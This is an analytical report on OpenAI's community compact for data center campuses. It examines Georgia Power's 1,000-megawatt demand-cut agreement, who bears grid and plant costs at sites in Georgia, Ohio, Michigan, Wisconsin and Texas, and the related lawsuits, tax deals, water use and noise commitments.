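A campus that draws less power during the few hours of highest demand each year can spare other customers some of the cost of new power plants. OpenAI's *Introducing the Grid Protectors Program*, which came out three days before the compact, describes a national effort to arrange cuts in power use at the company's future campuses. This separate program may explain why Deutscher listed such cuts among the November 5 commitments.

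OpenAI will agree separately with each utility on how much a campus can reduce its demand, how quickly and for how long, with no standard cut across the program, according to Geman (2026), in *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts*. The only agreement so far that specifies an amount is in Georgia, where Georgia Power may reduce supply to OpenAI's planned campus by up to 1,000 of about 3,200 megawatts.

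### Why a few hours a year cost so much

Utilities have to build for the hour of highest demand, so some of their plants and lines sit idle most of the time. Varun Sivaram founded the software company Emerald AI to help data centers adjust their power use. In Fortune (2025), he compared the grid to a superhighway with a rush hour "just a few hours per month".

Suppose a utility's customers draw 20 gigawatts at the peak, but more than 19 gigawatts in only 100 hours of the year. A new one-gigawatt campus that never cuts its demand would raise the peak to 21 gigawatts. With a 15% reserve, the utility would need another 1.15 gigawatts of power plants. If those plants cost $1.7 billion and customers repay 10% of that each year, they would pay about $170 million a year for plants that the campus needs in only 100 hours. If the campus needs an average of half a gigawatt from them in those hours,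 that power costs $3,400 per megawatt-hour before fuel, about 30 times this year's wholesale price in PJM.

If the campus instead cuts its demand whenever the total would pass 20 gigawatts, the utility doesn't need the plants. OpenAI made a milder argument to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale power markets and interstate transmission, that cuts at the peak could reduce the need for additional infrastructure.

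The saving depends on the utility trusting the campus to use less power when the grid is short. If the utility's planners doubt that it will, they will build the plants anyway, and the cuts will save little more than fuel.

### What Georgia Power can ask for

Georgia Power (2026) announced in July that it would be able to reduce the energy it delivers to the campus at certain times, under a 25-year agreement. It called the arrangement one of the largest of its kind at a single site in the country. If the utility used the full cut for 100 hours a year, the campus would give up very little energy:

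1,000 MW × 100 hours = 100,000 MWh

3,200 MW × 8,760 hours = about 28 million MWh

100,000 ÷ 28 million = about 0.4%

The share would be about 0.7% if the campus used only half its maximum on average, as Smith and colleagues estimate data centers generally do. Data centers have traditionally aimed to be available 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year. OpenAI's head of energy policy, John McCarrick, told Geman that a large competitor was still defending that standard a year ago, and added, "I don't think anybody's doing that now".

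The agreement still allows up to 2,200 megawatts of demand at the peak. With a 15% reserve, Georgia Power would need about 2,500 megawatts of generating capacity to serve it.

OpenAI says the 1,000-megawatt cut equals the average demand of roughly 700,000 households, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Grid Protectors Program to Ease Strain on U.S. Power Grid* (2026). At peak demand, when a home might draw three kilowatts, 1,000 megawatts would supply only about 330,000 homes.

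How much relief the grid gets also depends on how the contract measures the reduction. Suppose the campus is drawing 1,600 megawatts on a hot afternoon, half of its maximum. If the contract requires it to stay below 2,200 megawatts during an emergency, the grid gets no extra relief because the campus already complies. The campus would have to drop to 600 megawatts if the contract instead required a cut of 1,000 megawatts from its current use. The full 1,000-megawatt cut may also be unavailable at first, since Georgia Power will deliver the campus's supply in phases between 2028 and 2032.

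Neither company's announcements give the notice period, the maximum number of hours or any compensation. Georgia Power's director of regulatory affairs submitted the signed contract for 3,210 megawatts to the Georgia Public Service Commission "as trade secret in its entirety" in an August letter (Haswell, 2026). The utility had agreed the day before to file a public summary within ten days, according to a joint statement by Georgia Public Service Commission Staff and Georgia Power (2026), and that summary may include some of these terms.

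Three environmental groups had objected to the secrecy. NRDC's *Transparency, Accountability Needed in Open AI Contract with Georgia Power* lists what they wanted the utility to disclose, including exit terms, collateral and infrastructure costs. The list omits the terms for power cuts, which residents also need to judge what the 1,000 megawatts are worth. A cut that requires a day's notice helps only with peaks the utility can forecast, while one available on ten minutes' notice can also help when a power plant fails.

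Any compensation for using less power would affect OpenAI's claim to pay the full cost of its service. According to the legal news site Mondaq, a settlement that Georgia Power signed in December 2025 requires the utility to discuss "cost saving opportunities resulting from flexibility" with large customers. OpenAI may therefore be getting a lower price in exchange for flexibility. That wouldn't necessarily be a subsidy, because other customers could still benefit. For example, if the cuts saved the utility $170 million a year and OpenAI got a discount of $100 million, other customers would be $70 million better off.

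### Has the agreement lowered anyone's bill?

Georgia Power says the agreement will let it build fewer power plants for future growth. The agreement won't cancel plants that are already approved, and the December settlement, reached seven months before the OpenAI deal, covered certification of all the capacity the utility had requested.

When OpenAI launched the program, it mentioned savings of at least $15 a month for a typical residential customer from 2029. In their joint statement, Georgia Public Service Commission Staff and Georgia Power tie that figure to revenue from all the utility's large customers, so the savings shouldn't be credited to cuts in power use. The figure is also a promise of "downward pressure" on rates for three years, and other costs could still push bills up.

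### Ways to cut 1,000 megawatts

A campus can pause some of its computing, move work to another site, or keep its computers running on batteries or generators. The costs below are illustrative and assume a full 1,000-megawatt cut for 100 hours a year.

| Method | Approximate yearly cost | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Pause computing | $46 million in idle equipment | Users can't wait for some of the work |
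| Move work elsewhere | Little if another site can postpone its own work, $4 billion if a gigawatt of computers stands idle for it | The other site's grid may be short too |
| Four-hour batteries | $100 million | A cold snap can outlast them |
| Existing diesel generators | $28 million in fuel | Air pollution near the campus |

NVIDIA's *How AI Factories Can Help Relieve Grid Stress* equates 100 gigawatts of data centers with more than $2 trillion of investment, or $20 billion per gigawatt. If the equipment lasts five years, each gigawatt costs $4 billion a year to own, so pausing a data center wastes about $460 of equipment cost for every megawatt-hour it doesn't use. That is several times the usual price of electricity, so a data center has little reason to pause only because power is expensive. But pausing is still far cheaper than getting power from a plant that serves only the peak,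 which costs $3,400 per megawatt-hour.

Training a new AI model is the easiest work to pause. The computers save their progress regularly, so OpenAI can stop a run and continue from the last saved point. It can also slow the chips down, which usually reduces their power use more than their output. Answering users' questions is less flexible because people expect a reply in seconds, but OpenAI can send the questions to a data center in another region. Moving a large training run is harder because thousands of chips have to work closely together.

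Batteries let a campus draw less power from the grid without pausing any work. At an assumed $250 per kilowatt-hour of storage, batteries that could replace 1,000 megawatts for four hours would cost $1 billion, or about 5% of NVIDIA's figure for a one-gigawatt data center. The batteries then have to recharge, which adds to demand later the same day. During a cold snap that keeps demand high from evening until the next morning, they could run out when power is scarcest.

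Generators can run for longer, but residents would breathe the exhaust. Diesel engines emit fine particles and nitrogen oxides, which help form smog on the same hot days that strain the grid. Without modern exhaust controls, a campus's engines could plausibly release six kilograms of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour. At that rate, running them at 1,000 megawatts for 100 hours would produce 600 metric tons. Good controls could remove around 90% of that. Air permits may limit how long backup engines can run. OpenAI's July commitments for the Georgia campus don't rule out generators.

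Gas generators are cleaner, but buying them only for emergencies would be expensive. The on-site gas costs that Heatmap News reported are for plants that replace the grid, and running a plant for only 100 hours a year would spread its cost over far fewer megawatt-hours. The emergency plant would be much like the one the utility avoided building, except that OpenAI would pay for it.

### Why would a data center agree to this?

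In PJM, the capacity price alone could make it worthwhile for a campus to use less power when the grid is short. At the latest price of $325 per megawatt-day, 1,000 megawatts of capacity costs about $119 million a year. If PJM counted the campus's cuts in full, the campus would save more than twice the $46 million cost of leaving its computers idle, and it would push up its neighbors' capacity prices less.

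An earlier connection could be worth more than the cuts cost. On the same assumptions, each month of delay in powering a gigawatt of computers wastes about $330 million, seven times the yearly cost of the cuts. This helps explain why OpenAI asks in its blueprint for faster connections for flexible campuses.

*Power Access for AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that data centers will become flexible only if policy creates a market for flexibility. A legal requirement could also work. Geman reports that a Senate permitting bill would explicitly allow states to require data centers to limit their power use at certain times as a condition of grid service.

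### The Duke University estimate

According to NVIDIA, researchers at Duke University estimated that US grids could take 100 gigawatts of new data centers if these cut their electricity use by 25% for two hours at a time, for less than 200 hours a year. The cuts would amount to less than 0.6% of the data centers' maximum yearly energy use. For comparison, OpenAI's announcement cites a projection that total US data center capacity will pass 100 gigawatts by 2030.

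Taken literally, though, that description doesn't work for a grid that is already short of capacity. If 100 gigawatts of data centers cut their use by a quarter, they still draw 75 gigawatts, and the grid needs that much spare capacity in its tightest hour. PJM's latest auction left it 6.8 gigawatts below its reliability requirement before counting any further growth. The estimate makes more sense if 25% is an average, with much deeper cuts in the worst hours. A data center that agreed to lose a quarter of its power might have to shut down almost completely in those hours.

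Each additional flexible data center also increases the number of hours when cuts are needed. In the earlier example, the first flexible gigawatt has to cut its use only in the 100 hours when other customers draw more than 19 gigawatts. With a second gigawatt, cuts begin at 18 gigawatts, which might mean 400 hours. With five, cuts begin at 15 gigawatts and could happen on most summer afternoons. An estimate that assumes brief interruptions therefore applies only to a limited amount of new demand.

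Two-hour cuts suit a sharp peak in demand on a hot evening, and batteries could easily supply the missing power. Such short cuts are less useful in a winter storm that keeps demand high and disables power plants for two days.

NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the optimistic reading because it sells the chips that would fill those data centers and its venture capital arm has invested in Emerald AI. The point about spare capacity outside peak hours doesn't depend on NVIDIA's claims, but the 100 gigawatts is better read as a rough upper limit than as capacity developers can count on.

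### What have field tests tried?

NVIDIA reports that Emerald AI tested its software on a cluster of NVIDIA chips spread over several racks in Oracle's Phoenix cloud region. The trial is relevant to OpenAI because it used real AI equipment, but a campus that cuts 1,000 megawatts would have to coordinate thousands of racks and their cooling.

At a larger scale, the data center company Verrus and the National Renewable Energy Laboratory used a 70-megawatt data center testbed to demonstrate rapid cuts in power use and "islanding", in which a site disconnects from the grid and runs on its own power, according to CSIS. The demonstration ran on computing equipment other than the graphics chips used for most AI work, so it is better evidence about a building's power systems than about pausing AI training. Seventy megawatts is also only 7% of the cut that OpenAI has offered in Georgia.

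Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA launched the AI Energy Management Alliance on September 16, 2026, to promote flexible data centers and agree on common rules for them. According to *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance* (Parker, 2026), the alliance wants utilities to judge a data center by how quickly, how predictably and for how long it responds, regardless of the equipment it uses. That makes sense for the grid, which gets the same relief whether a data center pauses its computers or runs a diesel engine, but the engine is worse for people who live near it.

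The alliance also wants each data center's obligations settled before it connects, including when it must stay online during a brief disturbance. A sudden, unplanned drop of 1,000 megawatts in demand can destabilize the grid, just as losing a large power plant can. In return, the alliance asks for quicker connections for companies whose commitments utilities can verify. The most convincing test would be to have a data center cut its power use by the full promised amount, with no more notice than the contract allows, several times in a week, as a long heat wave might require.

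### The other 8,660 hours

Newsroom America reports that OpenAI acknowledges flexibility can't replace investment in new energy supply and transmission. Even with 100 hours of cuts, the Georgia campus could use almost 28 TWh a year, as much as 2.7 million average homes. Producing that electricity takes fuel all year, so the campus can raise other customers' energy costs even if it never adds to peak demand.

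Transmission lines can also be overloaded when the grid as a whole has plenty of power. Utilities often take lines out of service for maintenance in spring and autumn, when demand is low, and the remaining lines carry more. A campus that can cut its use within minutes might help, but only if its contract covers local overloads as well as regional shortages. The campus's own substation and lines still have to carry all 3,200 megawatts the rest of the time, so the cuts would do little to reduce the cost of that equipment.

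## Which OpenAI sites do the promises cover?

The compact applies to future campuses that OpenAI "owns and operates". Of the US sites OpenAI has announced, only the one in Effingham County, Georgia, seems to qualify. At the others, a partner such as Oracle, Microsoft or SB Energy builds or runs the data center, and OpenAI uses the computers.

| Site | Who develops, owns or runs it | Power supply | Size | Stage | Under the compact? |
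|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effingham County, Georgia | OpenAI, whose affiliate owns the land | Georgia Power | 3.2 GW | County approved the site plan in November | Probably |
| Pike County, Ohio | SB Energy | AEP's grid at first, then new plants | About 8 GW of computing | First 800 MW due in 2028 | No |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital, with Oracle | DTE Energy | About 1.4 GW | In development | No |
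| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage, with Oracle | WEC Energy Group | About 1 GW | Under construction | No |
| Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin | Microsoft | WEC Energy Group | — | In development | No |
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe, with Oracle | Texas grid and on-site gas | 1.2 GW | Operating | No |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy, with OpenAI | Mostly plants that SB Energy builds | 1.5 GW together with Lordstown | In development | Probably not |
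| Lordstown, Ohio | SB Energy | — | See Milam County | Announced in 2025 | No |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Oracle and partners | — | — | In development | No |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Oracle and partners | — | — | In development | No |

The Real Deal's *Texas opens arms to data centers as Abbott teases investment* (2025) put Stargate's planned capacity at seven gigawatts, before OpenAI announced its plans for Pike and Effingham counties. Adding those two brings the total to about 18 gigawatts, and Effingham accounts for less than a fifth of it. The share is approximate because some figures measure computing equipment and others grid connections.

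Other promises can still cover a site outside the compact. The January plan covers every Stargate site, an August letter to the governor of Texas covers "OpenAI-developed projects", and Effingham and Pike counties each have their own plan.

### Effingham County, Georgia

OpenAI is designing and developing this campus, which it calls Project Camellia, and an affiliate named Octans GA LLC bought the land in July. But OpenAI wrote that month that significant work remained on the project's financing and operating model, so it may not both own and operate the site.

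Project Camellia would fall outside the literal wording of the compact if OpenAI didn't both own and operate the campus. That would happen if OpenAI sold the campus to investors and leased it back, as companies often do to raise money, or if it hired a data center company to run the site. OpenAI could remove the doubt by writing the national commitments into the Georgia Community Compact that it promised in July.

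Georgia Power will deliver the campus's 3.2 gigawatts in phases between 2028 and 2032, and can withhold up to 1 gigawatt when the grid is short of power. OpenAI says it will pay the full cost of the infrastructure and electric service the project needs. It adds that under Georgia Public Service Commission rules, "those costs cannot be passed on to existing ...".

The commission adopted the main rule in January 2025. For new customers that use more than 100 megawatts, it lets Georgia Power set special terms, such as longer contracts and minimum bills, that keep other customers from paying the cost of serving them. The utility has to submit the contracts to the commission for review.

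OpenAI's summary overstates how automatic this protection is. The rule allows Georgia Power to write a contract that covers all the costs, but someone still has to estimate those costs and decide how much of a shared power plant or line the campus should pay for. Utility officials had approved the agreement by early November, according to a headline on WSB-TV's *OpenAI accused of racketeering, conspiracy over Georgia data center plan* (2026). Residents can't check the estimates because Georgia Power filed the contract as a trade secret.

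Other customers could also have to pay for a plant that outlasts OpenAI's contract. If Georgia Power built a $1 billion plant for the campus and recovered the cost evenly over 40 years, $375 million would still be unrecovered when OpenAI's 25-year agreement ended. Other customers would owe that sum, plus a return on it, unless OpenAI renewed, another large customer took its place or the contract required faster repayment. They would have use of the plant, but they might not need it.

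Unlike residents, the independent auditor that OpenAI has promised could compare the campus's payments with Georgia Power's costs, but only with access to the power contract. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement whether the auditor will have that access.

### What Effingham County gets

OpenAI will provide $80 million in community benefits over the life of the project, in addition to taxes. That would average $3.2 million a year over the 25 years of the power agreement. Separately, it offers up to $71 million in credits for Codex, its coding tool, to college and technical students throughout Georgia.

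An early grant of $4.8 million will provide free school meals for all 14,000 students in the county, EconoTimes reports. That comes to about $343 per student, or $1.90 a day over a 180-day school year. A school lunch costs more than that to provide, so the grant presumably supplements federal meal funding or covers less than a full year. It is unclear whether the $4.8 million counts toward the $80 million.

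Taxes could be worth much more, as OpenAI expects to pay hundreds of millions of dollars to the state and local governments and become the county's largest taxpayer. County leaders say the project could eliminate county property taxes on owner-occupied homes (Lannigan, 2026, *OpenAI Plans $20B Data Center in Effingham County*).

Octans paid $773.6 million for about 1,440 acres, or roughly $537,000 an acre, according to the Statesboro Herald's *OpenAI paid $773M for Effingham land, records show* (2026). The county's industrial development authority, which owned the land, received about $346.5 million. Another $406 million went to, or on behalf of, Savannah Industrial Development, a private company involved in developing the site.

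In August, the authority had discussed a price of about $350 million. That is close to the authority's own share, so it may have meant its proceeds rather than the full price. Even so, residents learned the total only when the financial records came out in November.

Lee (2026) reported in August, in *Effingham promises homeowner tax breaks from part of OpenAI windfall*, that local agencies had promised to use part of the money for homeowners' tax breaks but hadn't explained what they would do with the rest. The authority's proceeds are more than four times OpenAI's whole community fund, so how local officials spend them may affect residents more than anything in the compact.

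### The lawsuits over Project Camellia

OpenAI announced the project on July 22, writing that "showing up early is the right way to build trust", and held an open house the next day. Residents there said they felt blindsided and asked why there had been no public meetings or votes beforehand, according to Coastal Courier's *Open AI comes to Effingham* (2026).

The company described the site as part of an existing warehouse project that already had industrial zoning. In September, residents asked a court to declare the data center zoning invalid (Lee, 2026, *Citizen-led lawsuit challenges zoning for OpenAI Georgia data center*). They argue that the county broke open meetings law and ignored its own procedures in its zoning decision. Opponents have also raised concerns about electricity costs and environmental damage (Krugman, 2026, *Georgia Residents Sue Over OpenAI Data Center*).

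The land sale faces a separate challenge. Plaintiffs have asked a judge to void it without a trial, alleging that the development authority violated open meetings and public records laws, according to the Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Data Center Plaintiffs Ask Judge to Void Land Deal* (2026).

On November 6, the day after OpenAI published the compact, residents sued the company, the development authority and county officials for conspiracy and racketeering. Their lawyers allege a "concerted effort" to keep the project and the land deal secret until officials had, in effect, made the decisions. WSB-TV calls this the second suit against OpenAI over the project, while the Effingham Herald calls it the third Project Camellia suit, possibly because the Herald also counts suits that don't name OpenAI.

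Racketeering is a serious accusation and hard to prove, but the complaint about secrecy doesn't depend on proving it. Residents' basic objection is that they heard about the project only after officials had committed the land. The compact addresses that objection by promising early involvement and no nondisclosure agreements with officials, but it came more than three months too late to change how this project began.

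The campus also has local supporters. Susan Kraut, who runs the Effingham County Chamber of Commerce, told Data Centre Magazine that the campus could bring work to local contractors and broaden the county's revenue base.

County commissioners planned to vote on the site plan on election day but postponed the vote for two weeks after commissioner Roger Burdette asked for clearer assurances about noise and safety, according to Effingham Herald's *Effingham County Tables OpenAI Project Camellia Data Center Plan* (2026). On November 17 they approved the plan unanimously while opponents held up signs, and delayed a decision on a data center moratorium until January. Effingham Herald's *Effingham Approves OpenAI Site Plan, Tables Moratorium* (2026) reports that the project needs more approvals before construction can start. If a court voided the land sale or the zoning, OpenAI could lose the only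 announced campus that the compact seems to cover.

### Pike County, Ohio

OpenAI will be SB Energy's tenant at the PORTS-Pike campus. The site combines private land with cleaned-up federal land at the former Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant, which enriched uranium. *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* (Forster, 2026) describes it as a project that could be one of the largest data center campuses in the country.

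OpenAI gives the size as about 8 gigawatts "IT", which counts only the computing equipment. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to about 10 gigawatts at the meter, according to *Route 23, Ohio* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The larger number matters more for electricity customers because the grid and the new power plants have to supply all of it.

Because the national compact doesn't apply to a leased campus, residents will depend on the separate Ohio Community Compact. The principles OpenAI published for it in August don't mention financial assurance for other electricity customers, independent noise studies or nondisclosure agreements. OpenAI could still address all three in the Ohio compact if SB Energy agrees.

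OpenAI writes that SB Energy will pay for all the transmission lines and grid upgrades the campus needs, and that none of the cost will shift to customers in Ohio or the wider region. OpenAI is making this promise on behalf of another company. Whether other customers pay will also depend on how Ohio and federal regulators allocate the cost of the new 765-kilovolt lines, some of which will probably benefit other users.

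The promise doesn't mention PJM's capacity price. Channel Insider reports that SB Energy and SoftBank plan at least 10 gigawatts of new generation for the campus. That could offset most of the campus's effect on the capacity market, though a 10-gigawatt campus would need 11.5 gigawatts of plants with a 15% reserve.

Timing is a greater concern. The first phase will largely use AEP's existing equipment, while later phases need new power plants and lines. If the campus opens before its plants do, it will add to demand in a region that is already short of capacity for 2028. (PJM's forecast may already include some of that demand.)

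### What happens if OpenAI leaves Pike County?

OpenAI will start paying rent on each part of the campus only when SB Energy completes it. Nvidia, which will supply the chips, is supporting the credit for the first 4.25 gigawatts. It has also reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and nobody else takes it. If SB Energy had to sell the site, Nvidia would make up any loss in value, up to $105 billion, according to SiliconANGLE.

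That guarantee protects SB Energy and the companies that finance it. Households would benefit only indirectly, because a solvent SB Energy could keep paying the utility. Direct protection for households would have to come from the utility's contract and collateral, like those AEP Ohio's tariff requires.

### The $160 million, and a much larger tax deal

OpenAI says that it and SB Energy are providing more than $160 million in benefits for Pike County and Ohio residents. The total consists of $40 million from OpenAI for local priorities, $40 million that SB Energy had already promised, and up to $84 million in Codex credits.

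The credits make up just over half of the total. OpenAI will offer $100 each to about 844,000 students across Ohio, who have to claim the credits to benefit, so very little of their value will reach Pike County. The credits should cost OpenAI less than their $84 million face value, because they pay for its own product. OpenAI has promised $80 million in cash for local priorities, the same as in Effingham County, where the campus is about a third the size.

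OpenAI and SB Energy have also committed $6 million to childcare in Pike County, according to EconoTimes. It isn't clear whether this comes out of the $80 million.

The county's tax negotiations with SB Energy involve far more money. In a term sheet dated November 18, Pike County (2026) proposes a 15-year property tax exemption for each data center building. SB Energy would make other payments in return.

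| Payment | Amount | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| In place of property tax | $1.5 billion | Assumes 17 buildings, each paying for 15 years |
| Upfront capital | $300 million | A new port authority exempts construction materials from sales tax |
| Guaranteed minimum in place of local sales tax | $1.5 billion to $2.25 billion | Still depends on the company's talks with the state |
| Project coordination fund | Up to $6 million | Covers local governments' documented costs |

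(The coordination fund is separate from the $6 million for childcare.)

SB Energy would owe $120 million of the $1.5 billion even if no building opened. The rest would come from annual payments of about $5.4 million per operating building. An October article in *Beyond the PORTS Fence* (Salley, 2026) describes state environmental filings for six planned data center buildings and a large gas plant. If SB Energy built only those six buildings, the payments would total about $607 million instead of $1.5 billion.

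These sums also replace taxes the company would otherwise owe, so they aren't a net gain for the county. To judge the deal, residents would need to know how much tax the company would owe on the buildings without the exemption.

Salley (2026) reports in *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day* that the county's lawyers and officials finished the term sheet at 1:30 a.m. on November 18, and that the county commissioners approved it that day. In the non-binding document, the county invites public comments before it reaches a final agreement. Residents still have a chance to influence the terms, but few could have read them before the vote. If OpenAI wants the Ohio compact to reflect local priorities, it has a reason to ask SB Energy for a slower schedule next time.

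### Saline Township, Michigan

DTE Energy plans to supply this campus from existing plants and new batteries. OpenAI says the arrangement is "designed to help ensure" that it doesn't affect existing customers' supply or rates. That is a weaker promise than the one it made in Georgia, where it said rates "will not go up".

Existing customers could benefit if DTE has spare capacity and the campus helps pay the utility's fixed costs. But batteries only store electricity, so DTE will have to run its plants more or buy power to supply the campus throughout the year. That could raise the average cost of fuel and purchased power. The campus will also use spare capacity that DTE might have kept for other growth, so DTE could need another plant sooner.

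The Michigan Public Service Commission approved DTE's contracts for the campus, with conditions, in December 2025. It did not hold a contested case, the formal proceeding in which other parties can examine evidence and question witnesses. Attorney General Dana Nessel challenged the decision, objecting to the lack of a hearing and to the redactions in the public version of the contracts.

Her objection matters even if the contracts turn out to be good for other customers. DTE may have negotiated a price that covers every cost, but without a hearing, consumer advocates had little opportunity to test its calculations. OpenAI's January promise about electricity prices applies to this campus, but the company has not committed to publish the campus's electricity use or provide financial assurance.

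### Port Washington, Wisconsin

At Port Washington, Oracle and the data center company Vantage are relying on both individual contracts and a special rate that WEC Energy Group's local utility proposed for its very large customers. OpenAI says its partners will use the rate to underwrite "100% of the power infrastructure investment" and that the rate should protect other customers from the cost of new equipment.

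A tariff has an advantage over a confidential contract because the utility must publish it and apply it to every customer that qualifies. Consumer advocates can examine its terms before the commission approves them, and a later data center can't quietly negotiate a discount from the standard charges. Microsoft's campus in Mount Pleasant, which OpenAI will use, is in the same utility's territory, so the rate could affect both sites.

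The tariff could still leave other customers paying for shared equipment. OpenAI says WEC and the developers are planning new generation for the Port Washington campus, including solar power and batteries. If a rule charges the data center for 100% of "dedicated" investment but the utility classifies too little of it as dedicated, other customers would pay part of the bill.

As in Michigan, the January plan applies and the compact doesn't. Mount Pleasant residents also have Microsoft's promise, reported by The Energy Mag, to seek rates that cover the full cost of new generation, transmission and grid upgrades for its data centers.

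OpenAI's partners say they will invest at least $175 million in local infrastructure and water restoration in Wisconsin. In April, OpenAI announced a donation, with Vantage and Oracle, to the education foundation that serves Port Washington and neighboring Saukville, but didn't give the amount. Neither payment settles the dispute over tax incremental districts that Port Washington's voters took up earlier in the year.

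### Abilene and the letter to Texas

The compact doesn't cover the Abilene campus, for two reasons. The campus is already operating, so it isn't a future campus, and it runs on Oracle's cloud infrastructure in buildings that Crusoe developed. OpenAI still calls it "our first campus", which could easily lead residents to expect the compact to apply.

The January promise not to raise local electricity prices should cover Abilene because it is a Stargate site. But OpenAI's plan describes specific power arrangements only for Wisconsin, Michigan and Milam County, Texas, so it is harder to tell who pays for what in Abilene.

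Texas divides much of its transmission cost according to demand during four 15-minute peaks each summer. A data center that runs its own generators or pauses work at those times can reduce its share, even though it uses the lines all year. Using less grid power during the peaks can help the grid, but it can also leave households paying more of the cost of existing lines.

Before OpenAI wrote to Governor Greg Abbott, he had told state regulators to act on these charges. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans* (2026) gave the state's Public Utility Commission until July 31 to begin reducing residential customers' transmission costs. On August 3, Abbott ordered the commission and ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, to audit every data center seeking a connection. According to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive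 Data Center Audit* (2026), no data center project could move forward until the audit was finished, and projects that didn't meet the requirements would be refused a connection.

In a letter to Abbott four days later, Ruddarraju promised that OpenAI would structure its projects so that the infrastructure costs they cause "are not shifted onto residential or small-business customers". He also promised to support new generation and give the state timely information about electricity use, water use and public incentives. Abbott announced on August 10 that OpenAI had agreed to his standards, as Elgin Courier's *Open AI commits to comply with Gov. Abbott’s data center standards* (2026) reported.

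The promise on costs doesn't protect factories or other large businesses, and it covers infrastructure costs but not higher wholesale prices. It applies to "OpenAI-developed projects", a different category from campuses that OpenAI owns and operates. Crusoe developed Abilene, so the promise may not cover it. Milam County is more ambiguous, because SB Energy plans to build most of the power supply there but OpenAI describes the campus as one "we're developing together". The letter could therefore cover Milam County even though the compact probably doesn't.

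The audit gave OpenAI a strong incentive to cooperate, since a campus without a grid connection may have to wait for its own power plant. The letter doesn't specify a penalty. Abbott also pledged to work with lawmakers in the next legislative session to put his protections into law, which could extend them to data centers in Texas regardless of who develops them.

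## Do the promises on water, noise and jobs answer residents' objections?

The cooling systems OpenAI describes for its newest campuses would use very little water on site, which answers a common objection to data centers if the company builds them as planned. Its promises on noise and jobs are weaker, because OpenAI promises only to publish studies and forecasts, not to achieve a particular result. The commitments also leave out air pollution, although a neighbor of OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, already complains about the gas turbines there.

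### Cooling and water

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. A data center can get rid of that heat by evaporating water in cooling towers. Evaporating about 400 gallons removes the heat from one megawatt-hour of electricity, so a campus that ran at one gigawatt and relied entirely on evaporation would lose 9.6 million gallons a day:

1,000 MW × 24 hours × 400 gallons = 9.6 million gallons

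That much water would supply 32,000 households using 300 gallons a day each. It is 19 times the amount that triggers a public vote in Grove City, Ohio.

OpenAI's promise to prioritize "closed-loop or low-water cooling" doesn't guarantee low water use. A closed-loop system recirculates its water but still has to release the heat. If it does so through large radiators that warm the outdoor air, the campus needs little water after the first fill. But an operator can also connect the loop to an evaporative cooling tower, which then consumes about as much water as it would without the closed loop.

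OpenAI has been more specific about individual sites. It says the data center in Pike County, Ohio, will use air-cooled closed loops instead of cooling towers, and it compares the cooling system at the Georgia site to a car radiator. It expects each campus to use about as much water as an office building with a similar number of people.

Neither announcement gives a figure for water use in gallons, though OpenAI says it will publish the Pike County campus's expected use once the design is final. If each of the 2,500 long-term workers there used 15 gallons a day, their daily total would be about 37,500 gallons, while evaporative cooling for 8 gigawatts of computers could consume 77 million. OpenAI also says the campus will use much less water than the uranium enrichment plant that once occupied the site, but that plant needed enormous amounts of electricity and cooling, so the campus could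 use much less water and still use a lot.

"Low-water" systems are harder to judge. Some use outdoor air for most of the year and evaporate water only in hot weather. A one-gigawatt campus that relied on evaporation for 15 days a year would average about 395,000 gallons a day over the year, which is below Grove City's threshold. But it would use 9.6 million gallons on each of those 15 days, probably when the town's own supply was under the most strain. Because these peaks don't show up in a yearly total, OpenAI's published figures would be more useful if they included the highest daily use.

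Air cooling also tends to use more electricity than evaporative cooling. A radiator can't cool water below the temperature of the surrounding air, as evaporation can, so the campus may have to run refrigeration equipment on hot afternoons. Newer chips that tolerate warmer water reduce this extra demand. If air cooling added 5% to the demand of a one-gigawatt campus at the peak, the grid would have to supply another 50 megawatts.

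The power plants that supply data centers use water too. An efficient gas plant with cooling towers evaporates roughly 200 gallons per megawatt-hour, so supplying a one-gigawatt campus around the clock could take 4.8 million gallons a day, half as much as evaporative cooling would use at the campus. Solar farms and air-cooled gas plants need far less. OpenAI says later phases of the Pike County campus will require new power plants, including gas plants, but its comparison with an office building covers only the data center. The site-level water reports it promises in the compact probably wouldn't cover a utility's power plant either.

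### Noise

Saving water can make a data center campus louder, because air cooling needs many fans that run day and night. Backup generators are noisier but usually run only for tests and emergencies, while turbines that supply a site's main power can run all the time. In Sterling, Virginia, some residents never get a break from the buzzing of gas turbines at a data center owned by Vantage, according to NRDC's *The AI Boom Is Stressing the Grid*. Vantage is one of OpenAI's partners in Port Washington, Wisconsin.

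For a noise study, a consultant typically measures the background sound at nearby homes in decibels, then uses a computer model to estimate how much the new equipment will add. The consultant can measure again once the site is running. Doubling the number of identical fans adds only three decibels, which people barely notice. Ten times as many fans add ten decibels, which most people hear as about twice as loud. Moving twice as far from a small source takes off about six decibels, so the layout of a campus greatly affects how loud it is at nearby homes.

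Two honest noise studies of the same campus can give different impressions. Suppose a home normally gets 45 decibels from the campus, and 65 during a one-hour generator test. The average over the day is 52 decibels, a level residents never hear. The usual scale also gives less weight to low-frequency sound because human ears are less sensitive to it, but a low hum passes through walls more easily than a high one. A useful study for residents should therefore report night-time levels and low-frequency sound separately, measured at the nearest homes.

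In the commitments that Slashdot reproduces, OpenAI promises independent noise studies but sets no maximum noise level. If a study found 65 decibels outside a bedroom window, the company would keep its promise by publishing the result. Residents would have to rely on a local noise ordinance, if they have one, or on a limit in the local compact. That limit would also need a deadline for fixing a breach, because if studies took place only once a year, residents could wait months for the next measurement.

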